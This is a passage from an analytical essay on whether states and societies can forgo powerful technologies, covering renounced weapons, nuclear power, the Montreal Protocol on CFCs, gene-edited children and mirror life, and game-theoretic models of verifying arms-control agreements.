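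| Case | Within reach? | Real advantage? | Ready substitute? | Own choice? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons | Yes, it had them | Yes, according to its own trials | Nuclear weapons | Yes | Since 1969 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes, it had them | Its leaders apparently thought so | Nuclear weapons | It promised, then cheated | Not before 1992, if ever |
| Declared chemical weapons | Yes, eight states had them | Some | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Mostly, though not in Syria | Since 1997, with violations |
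| Radiological weapons | Yes, several states tested them | Small | Nuclear weapons | Yes | Since the 1950s for the superpowers |
| Weather modification | Partly | Doubtful | Ordinary bombing | Yes, after exposure in the press | Since 1972 |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Small | Rifles, temporary dazzlers | Yes | Since 1995 |
| Teller's bomb | Probably | Very small | Many smaller bombs | Yes | Since the 1950s |
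| Tokugawa firearms | Yes, in large numbers | Little in peacetime | Swords, but guns never disappeared | Production controls, not a ban | About two centuries of stagnation |

As the fourth column shows, in every lasting case the state had another way to do the same job, and for the great powers it was usually nuclear weapons. These cases refute the loose idea that states build and keep every weapon that works, but they can't refute the strong version of the inevitability claim, which is about advantages that nothing else can provide.

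But a substitute doesn't guarantee restraint. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union both had huge nuclear arsenals, yet the United States was destroying its germ weapons while the Soviet Union was expanding its programme. One difference may have been secrecy at home. According to Leitenberg, a small group of senior scientists and military officials kept the Soviet programme going, and no newspaper or parliament could find out about it. American journalists exposed the cloud-seeding operation within a few years, and Congress then held hearings. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because American agencies kept many secrets too, but an agreement is easier to trust when a partner's own citizens can expose cheating.

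Doubtful military value also explains much of this restraint, but a weapon's value depends on the enemy. A ban that holds because a weapon is useless can start to fail when somebody finds a use for it. Poison gas achieves little against a modern army with protective equipment, but Assad used it against rebels and civilians who had none. If the accounts from Ukraine are right, Russian troops found a use for tear gas because trench warfare had returned.

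The effect of public revulsion is harder to assess. It clearly helped with lasers and poison gas, but people find it easier to condemn a weapon that their own army doesn't need. It had no effect on the Soviet programme because the public didn't know about it. Many people have been horrified by nuclear weapons since 1945, but they haven't persuaded the countries that own them to give them up.

Verfassungsblog suggests that restraint has also been easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to a working product, no profitable uses along the way, and a single institution in charge. Teller's bomb fits this description well, since one laboratory was behind it and the military was its only possible customer. Chemical weapons don't fit it at all, because the chemical industry is enormous and profitable and works with many of the same materials. States still managed to agree on a ban with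 inspections that the industry could accept.

A state that gives up a weapon because it has a substitute may return to it if the substitute stops looking reliable. In 1964 the United States cancelled a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its route and was frightening even to test. American ballistic missiles could already reach the Soviet Union, so the United States did not need it. Russia later feared that American missile defences might stop its own ballistic missiles, and it revived the idea. In October 2025 Putin announced that a Russian nuclear-powered cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres.

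## Civilian technologies that were banned, slowed or left unused

Giving up a civilian technology mostly means losing money, and sometimes lives that the technology would have saved, whereas a government that renounces a weapon has to worry about its enemies. More people also have a say over civilian technology, because companies want to sell products and scientists want to publish, and neither group takes orders from a defence ministry. Some technologies that could threaten humanity's survival may come out of ordinary laboratories, so it matters whether people have ever given up profitable technologies as well as weapons.

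### Three expensive refusals

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases in which, according to its researcher Jeffrey Heninger, people held back mainly because of harm to others. It estimates what they gave up as follows:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organizations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
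| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |

These are very rough guesses. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, gives a lower estimate of the benefit of challenge trials, at "many thousands" of lives and between billions and trillions of dollars. The totals also combine the benefits to everyone, and few people are tempted by a benefit that goes to someone else. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

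Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), it could stop global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year of the trillions of dollars shown in the table.

Before 2006, scientists treated solar geoengineering as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, which kept funding scarce, and environmental groups helped stop both of the outdoor experiments that researchers attempted between 2010 and 2023. Governments won't use the technology until experiments show that the risks are small, but opponents cite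 the lack of safety evidence as a reason not to run them.

Some opponents of solar geoengineering don't think experiments would help. *Precaution Means Non-Use*, the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's reply to a UN working paper, argues that no existing international system could govern the technology fairly, however much researchers learned about it.

Global warming is not yet damaging enough for anyone to expect governments to be deliberately cooling the climate already, so this case is mainly evidence that scientists can hold back research. That restraint has weakened. In May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, possibly including small outdoor experiments. That October Stardust, a company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million.

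Nuclear power is a better test, because it works and similar countries made opposite choices about it. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The United States never banned reactors, but increasingly strict safety rules made them very expensive. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Companies then almost stopped building them.

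AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the slow adoption of nuclear power cost the United States. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price. Construction makes up about 80 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so matching South Korea would cut that cost from $150 per megawatt-hour to $60. The report estimates a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, would therefore save $16 billion a year, while replacing natural gas would save roughly nothing.

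The estimate of lives lost is just as sensitive to its assumptions. AI Impacts gets 20,000 deaths a year by applying an average death rate for coal. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed only about 1,600 deaths to pollution from American coal plants in 2020, after many of the dirtiest plants had closed or installed better filters.

The German figures are firmer, because the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha studied actual closures. They found that shutting half of Germany's reactors added about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The avoided waste and accident risk were worth $0.2 billion. The case fits AI Impacts' definition badly because, although Germans gave up something valuable, many of them feared for their own safety.

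Challenge trials, which test a vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers, are the weakest of the three cases. Researchers first infected volunteers with the COVID virus only after several vaccines were in use, but ethics boards seem to have hesitated because the disease was new and poorly understood, not because they objected to the method. Asimov Press' *Deliberate Dysentery* describes such trials as standard practice for vaccines against malaria, dengue and yellow fever, and *Human Challenge Trial of a Nucleoside-Modified Messenger Ribonucleic Acid Influenza Vaccine* (Lindert, Mann and colleagues, 2025) used one for flu. Pfizer and Moderna also might not have earned more by finishing a month or two sooner.

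AI Impacts' research is most useful for explaining why such restraint lasts. Regulators are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, so they have good reason to refuse. And when people stop using a technology, they mostly stop improving it, because engineers learn to build things cheaply by building a lot of them. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger points out that even countries now building reactors use designs from before 1970.

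American nuclear reactors became harder to build during decades of neglect. This is some evidence against Bostrom's view that neglected technologies get easier to develop until somebody develops them.

But going without new reactors was easy while gas was cheap and demand for electricity barely grew. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* argues that the revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power, and that officials use a supposed race with China to justify dropping safety limits. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) makes a similar argument. If they are right, international rivalry is now undoing a restraint that had little to do with it.

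### How the world gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are the best example of states jointly giving up a profitable technology, though AI Impacts lists them only as a plausible case that it has not studied. CFCs were cheap, non-flammable and barely toxic, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs go after they are released. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone and passes it to a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules this way. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

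The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned CFCs in most spray cans, where they were easy to replace. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and producers called the science speculative. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to little more than doing research and sharing information. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s.

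On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. They signed before scientists had proved that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined, after negotiators let the Soviet Union finish factories it was already building.

The United States could sign the Montreal Protocol without much trust in other countries. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country took part. A rich country would therefore have gained from giving up CFCs alone, unlike a state that refuses a decisive weapon.

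Producers also dropped their opposition. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade. In 1986 it accepted the need for international limits, and in March 1988, days after an American-led panel reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere too, it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it could hope to earn more from new replacements than from an old chemical that anyone could make. A worldwide rule also suited DuPont better than an American one, which would have left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs.

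The Montreal Protocol's trade measures penalized countries that stayed outside it. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Ordinarily, when most countries stop making something, those that continue can take over the business, but a country that kept making CFCs outside the treaty would have lost its customers.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, but this did not satisfy China and India, which expected to need many cheap refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out billions of dollars. Members also tightened the limits several times, eventually requiring rich countries to stop making CFCs for almost all uses by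 1996 and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

In 2009 the Montreal Protocol and its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, became the first UN treaties that every state had joined. Members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. A UN scientific assessment published in January 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. In a NASA simulation of a world without the protocol, two-thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

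Some producers cheated. From about 2012, emissions of one of the main CFCs rose, although every country reported that it had stopped production. Scientists using instruments in South Korea and Japan traced around half or more of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Scientists could detect the cheating by sampling the air, without entering factories, so checking compliance hardly raised the transparency–security trade-off.

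The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence against the naivety claim, since rivals made an agreement, kept it and corrected a serious violation. It is much weaker evidence against the inevitability claim, because people kept their refrigerators and replaced only the chemicals inside them. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those too.

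### Cloning and gene-edited children

Nobody has credibly reported cloning a human being, although scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep from an adult cell in 1996 and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. This is a weak example of restraint because few people want a clone, and the low success rate in animals suggests that trying to make one would be dangerous for mother and child. Barnett and colleagues also mention the slow payoff.

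Dozens of countries forbid cloning to produce a baby, but no worldwide treaty does. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, and hardly any government disagreed with its aim. The United States and others insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and China wanted to allow. In 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, though its drug regulator claims the power to stop it.

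More people want heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's genes so that the child and its descendants inherit the change. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. The rules vary widely, from a European convention that binds about 30 countries to a clause that Congress has renewed in annual spending laws to keep the American regulator from considering applications.

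In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from the experiment was born later. Chinese guidelines already forbade such experiments but carried no clear criminal penalty. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited or cloned embryos.

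Heninger lists human gene editing among his precedents for restraint, noting that one researcher did it "before he was arrested". The example is somewhat weaker than he suggests, because the authorities acted only after the gene-edited twins had been born and both a journalist and the researcher, He Jiankui, had made the project public. A more discreet scientist might have continued for years. The reaction still probably deterred others, since most researchers need jobs, grants and colleagues.

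In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said they were working on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries where the law might permit embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will establish whether the method is safe before anyone tries to have a child with it. In May 2025 three organizations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

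Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so a ban on editing embryos is fairly easy to accept for now. The ban would be harder to maintain if parents came to believe that editing could make their children healthier or smarter than testing can, because clinics could operate as long as one country allowed them.

### Mirror life

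Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one of the two. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. It does not exist, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that scientists might be able to create it in the next ten to 30 years.

If a mirror bacterium escaped, immune systems and natural predators might be unable to stop it. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers rate the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high", with possible outcomes that include a catastrophe for humanity, according to a United Nations University summary of their brief. Mirror life, which no army has asked for, may therefore be an existential-scale technology.

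In December 2024 an international group of scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* puts their number at 38. Many had at first been sceptical of the danger. The geneticist George Church had said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, but he signed the warning. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, who thinks that "pretty much everyone" now agrees.

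They agree much less about where to stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies mirror genomes and some other technologies as possible key steps towards a living mirror organism, but researchers want mirror molecules for medicine and basic science. *Mirror Life* (2025) points to a *Nature* commentary by Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules in China, on whether that whole field should stop. At a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for a few narrow red lines instead of global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. His approach seems sensible, given that a dispute over research embryos blocked the cloning treaty.

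International bodies have so far mostly issued statements. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that an appeal signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder merely added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

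The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. This includes creating mirror organisms, according to a footnote. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

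The policy governs federal funding, so it does not make creating mirror life a crime. According to another footnote, stopping all such research would take further legislation. Institutions that receive no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, though those that don't may lose future grants. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that some infectious disease experts think the policy as a whole will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, so the policy may change under another administration.

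No treaty forbids creating mirror life for peaceful research. The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulating the key technologies that enable it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests using existing or new international institutions to write down a norm against creating mirror life.

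Forgoing mirror life would sacrifice little at this stage because no company sells it and no workforce depends on it. Chemists also don't need living mirror cells to make many of the mirror molecules that might be useful as medicines. By contrast, DuPont had decades of CFC sales to defend, and embryo-editing companies already have investors, so governments may never find a technology easier to ban than mirror life is today.

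### Do these cases need a world authority?

CFCs are the only case here in which a worldwide treaty was the main restraint. National politics and regulation stopped nuclear reactors. Heritable gene editing is rare because many governments separately passed similar rules, and geoengineering experiments failed largely because scientists and campaigners opposed them.

Heninger thinks this kind of ordinary restraint can achieve a lot. He was responding to people, including Matthew Barnett, who feared that a permanent halt to AI would require a worldwide police state. Heninger argues that most innovation in any field happens in a few cities, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually doesn't reappear abroad. Countries that ignore international norms rarely attract the best researchers. Copying a technology is much easier than inventing it, so he thinks it is easier to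 prevent an invention than to stop it from spreading. He admits that most of his historical cases have lasted only about 50 years.

His argument is strongest when the leading countries already agree. If most capable laboratories are in two rival countries, a rule in one does little, and somebody has to persuade the other. Zhu's work shows that American funding rules alone can't determine the future of mirror biology.

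The number of violations the world can survive matters even more. Italy could give up reactors whatever France did. A few illegal CFC factories slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery. He Jiankui's experiment seriously wronged three children by exposing them to unknown risks, but it endangered no one outside their families. Separate national rules are good enough for technologies like these, and a treaty is useful mainly for bringing in countries that would otherwise profit by staying out.

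With mirror life, one scientist like He Jiankui could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even if countries adopted similar rules independently, the rules would have to cover every country with a capable laboratory, including private ones, and somebody would have to notice if a government stopped enforcing them. This coverage and monitoring would be a form of global oversight, though it would require far less than a world government.

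Scientists' own restraint can allow time to build global oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that researchers once paused their own experiments for fear of creating a dangerous virus, and that this pause led to American government rules on such work. But Crutzen made geoengineering respectable, which suggests that one eminent dissenter can weaken a taboo within a few years. Mirror life could be possible in ten years, less than the 13 that passed between Molina and Rowland's discovery and the Montreal Protocol.

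## The argument that rival states cannot trust each other to comply

If a government signed a ban on mirror life and then broke it in secret, no world police force could stop it. The naivety claim starts from this fact. As an argument it has four steps:

1. No world government enforces promises between states.
2. A state that breaks an agreement while its rival keeps it gains an advantage.
3. States can often hide what they are doing.
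4. Every government knows this about the others, so rivals either break their agreements or never make them.

The argument starts from the absence of any authority above states that could keep them from fighting. Hardly anyone disputes this premise, and the political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that most analysts of war begin from it. But the United States and Russia destroyed their chemical weapons without anyone forcing them to, so the lack of an enforcer does not by itself show that rivals cannot trust each other to comply. Whether they can depends on how much a state would gain by cheating and how well it could hide the cheating, and both vary greatly between technologies.

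### Two games

Two simple models from game theory describe states deciding whether to keep an agreement. In the tables below, the numbers are invented, higher numbers are better, and state A's result comes first.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
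| A cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to comply with an agreement or cheat, and score each outcome so that higher numbers are better. If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cheat and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each by complying. Better communication would not help, because a state gains by cheating even when it is certain that its rival will comply.

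The stag hunt comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave to catch a hare.

| Stag hunt | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cheats | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here a state wants to cheat only if it expects the other to cheat. With these numbers, A should comply if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to comply.

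Visits, exchanges of information or a record of kept promises can give states in a stag hunt the reassurance they need. In a prisoner's dilemma, states need a penalty for cheating, which they can create themselves if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. Suppose each complies until it catches the other cheating, and then cheats forever. A cheater gets 4 a round instead of 3 until its rival finds out, and only 1 a round after that. If states value each round at 95 per cent of the one before, cheating leaves a state better off only if it stays hidden for at least 22 rounds. Compliance in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore much easier to sustain when cheating is hard to hide.

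This remedy does not work if the first successful act of cheating ends civilization, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. But a government that understood this would not want to build the technology even if its rival abstained, which makes the situation more like a stag hunt. The worst case may be two governments that disagree about the danger, because the one that thinks it can control the technology is tempted to cheat, and the other, which wants only reassurance, cannot get it.

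### Colin Gray's paradox

According to LibraryCat's summary of *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that the more states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in serious limits on their weapons. He called this the Arms Control Paradox. Sibylle Bauer summarizes it as the claim that arms control is possible only when it is unnecessary.

Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, applies this argument to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He points out that the United States wants arms control agreements with Russia and China, but neither wants nor needs them with Britain or France. In his view, Russia and China are arming to overturn the world order that the United States is trying to preserve, so they will not accept limits that defeat that purpose. He favours talking to them but not negotiating. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control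 Myths*, adds that the United States keeps its treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore any that become inconvenient.

Skeptics have some good evidence. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty from the start. Jervis, who was much more sympathetic to arms control, thought it was no accident that arms control made its greatest progress just as the Soviet system was liberalizing.

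But Gray's paradox overlooks what Jervis calls the fundamental postulate of arms control, that even hostile states almost always share some military interests, such as avoiding an accidental war. Trachtenberg's own example also looks different over a longer period. In 1921 the United States and Britain were both planning large fleets of new battleships, and they did need an agreement to stop.

The paradox is also hard to test, because if two enemies sign an agreement, a follower of Gray can say that they were not very hostile or that the weapons were not very important. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 shows the difficulty. Trachtenberg counts it as a failure because American officials hoped it would slow the Soviet missile build-up, which instead sped up. But the treaty limited defences against missiles, and both superpowers largely kept those limits for thirty years, apart from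 one illegal Soviet radar. So although the treaty did poorly as a way to bring friendship or fewer missiles, it suggests that enemies can keep an agreement about an important weapon.

### A model of secret cheating

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states keep arming when they could in principle negotiate the settlement that their arms race would eventually lead to, and save the money. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2 per cent of its economic output. Fear of secret cheating seems an incomplete explanation, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman therefore need to explain why states so often refuse inspections.

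In their model, two states dispute something, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each round. State A does the monitoring and state B may arm. Each round goes as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to inspection, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting it also leads to conflict.
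3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment may succeed or fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and A has to make B better offers from then on.
4. If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt. A sometimes misses cheating but never sees cheating that did not happen.

In the model, B arms if there is no deal, and A either tolerates this or fights. A expects B to arm, so B gains nothing by hiding its intentions. B keeps inspectors out because what they saw would help A in a conflict.

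With a deal, A offers B a larger share in return for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it catches B cheating. In a closed deal, A relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where:

- δ is the value of the next round compared with this one, between 0 and 1.
- λ is the chance that one round of investment in arms succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has failed.
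- S is the surplus, the amount the two states save between them by avoiding arming and conflict. It is also the most that A can offer B for complying.
- k is the cost to B of one round of investment.
- G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished.

The left side is the reward B stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. B loses the reward if the investment succeeds, because success is public, or if the investment fails and A notices. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost.

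The numbers in this example are invented. If δ is 0.95, the whole future of the dispute is worth 20. Without a deal, A would get 12 and B would get 6, and conflict would destroy the remaining 2, so the surplus S is 2. B would get 14 if it managed to arm, so G is 14 − 6 = 8. Both λ and k are 0.1.

The right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.66. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2 = 0.19 + 1.71τ, so the deal works if τ is at least about 0.27. A can miss cheating in nearly three rounds out of four and still deter it, because B has so much to lose.

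If B can arm twice as fast, so that λ is 0.2, the necessary detection chance rises to about 0.68, because B is more likely to finish before A catches it.

Rivals usually have to monitor each other, and the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* extends the model to this case. Both states then need a share of the surplus as a reward for complying. If both have the numbers in the first example and the surplus is still 2, each needs about a 0.66 chance of detecting the other's cheating, instead of 0.27. A worldwide agreement would presumably have to spread its benefits across many more states that might be tempted to cheat.

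The amount of monitoring an agreement needs also depends on the size of the limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a cap of zero. A few hidden bombs matter much less when the other side has a hundred than when it has none. Bans on possession, which advocates of oversight usually want for the most dangerous technologies, are therefore among the hardest agreements to check.

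### When inspectors see too much

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can agree to an open deal and admit inspectors, which raises τ. Suppose inspectors could learn only whether B was arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of inspection short of perfect would then always be enough for a deal, however tempted B is to cheat and however little A trusts it. A would catch cheating quickly enough to be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming.

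Real inspectors also learn other things, such as how well a military base is defended, so an open deal has to meet a second condition:

1 + δE − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)F] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here E is what A could get by attacking or out-arming B while B is open to inspection. N is what B would get once armed, and F is what B would get without a deal after closing itself to inspection again. The left side is the total the two states could get by walking away from the deal, and the right side is the total they have to share.

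In the example, N is 14, F is 6 and the total is 20, so E can be at most about 13.3. Without inspections, A would get 12 from a conflict. If inspections raise that to 13, a deal may still be possible. If they raise it to 14, A would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement, and B, expecting this, refuses to let the inspectors in.

Under the transparency–security trade-off, states A and B cannot make a deal if the least openness A can accept is more than the most B can accept.

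Coe and Vaynman conclude that this trade-off, not fear of cheating alone, blocks agreements. That is correct within the model, but distrust still plays a part, since B keeps inspectors out because it does not trust A with what they would find. This kind of distrust is easier to address. Negotiators can design inspections that reveal less even while the two countries remain rivals, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

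The trade-off is mildest when a forbidden activity happens far from other secrets. Plants that make bomb material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and could happen on any of a country's military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not military sites.

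### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and eliminate its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials mostly took as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

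Spies and satellites could not have verified Iraq's compliance with a deal that kept inspectors out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence had failed to see how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced. For years after the war, Iraq concealed most of its biological programme, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Coe and Vaynman draw on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz to explain why an open deal failed too. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam while demanding inspections, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to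 places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

This is a convincing explanation of Iraq's behaviour. Coe and Vaynman also claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off, which is more doubtful. American leaders wanted Saddam gone for several reasons, and some might not have accepted any proof that he had disarmed. Also, since Iraq meant to restart its programmes, inspections would have had to continue indefinitely.

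### Battleships, but not aircraft

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the largest warships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It set a maximum size for each ship and its guns, and a total tonnage for each navy. Japan was allowed six tons of battleships for every ten allowed to Britain or the United States. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships.

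Neither treaty provided for inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open where spies and journalists could see them. In 1932 the British Admiralty told ministers that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

The same governments spent years discussing limits on armies and air forces without agreeing on any. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription had millions of trained men who looked like civilians. Inspections could have dealt with both problems. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and even the French admitted that the inspections had worked.

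But Britain did not want inspectors in its own depots. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the Admiralty relied on other countries not knowing this. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against a German attack. Ministers feared that if inspectors revealed "the bareness of the cupboard", France would stop believing the promise. The Americans similarly worried that Japan would discover too much about their defences in the Philippines.

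This is probably the best evidence for the model, because it compares the same governments in the same period. The difference in what outsiders could see can explain why they limited ships but not aircraft, while general hostility cannot.

The naval treaties also show the limits of a concluded agreement, since the powers spent less on large warships but kept arming in other ways. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that Germany and Japan cheated on their naval commitments. After leaving the treaties, Japan began building the giant battleship *Yamato* behind screens in 1937, and Western navies did not learn its true size for years. The ship violated no agreement, but its secrecy suggests that the Admiralty had been too confident about what spies would notice.

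### Counting missile silos

In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. It asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. As Coe and Vaynman describe, American officials had private doubts about the proposal, because Soviet inspectors in American factories might have learned secrets about warheads.

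In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which froze the number of missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites with making this possible. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited the launchers.

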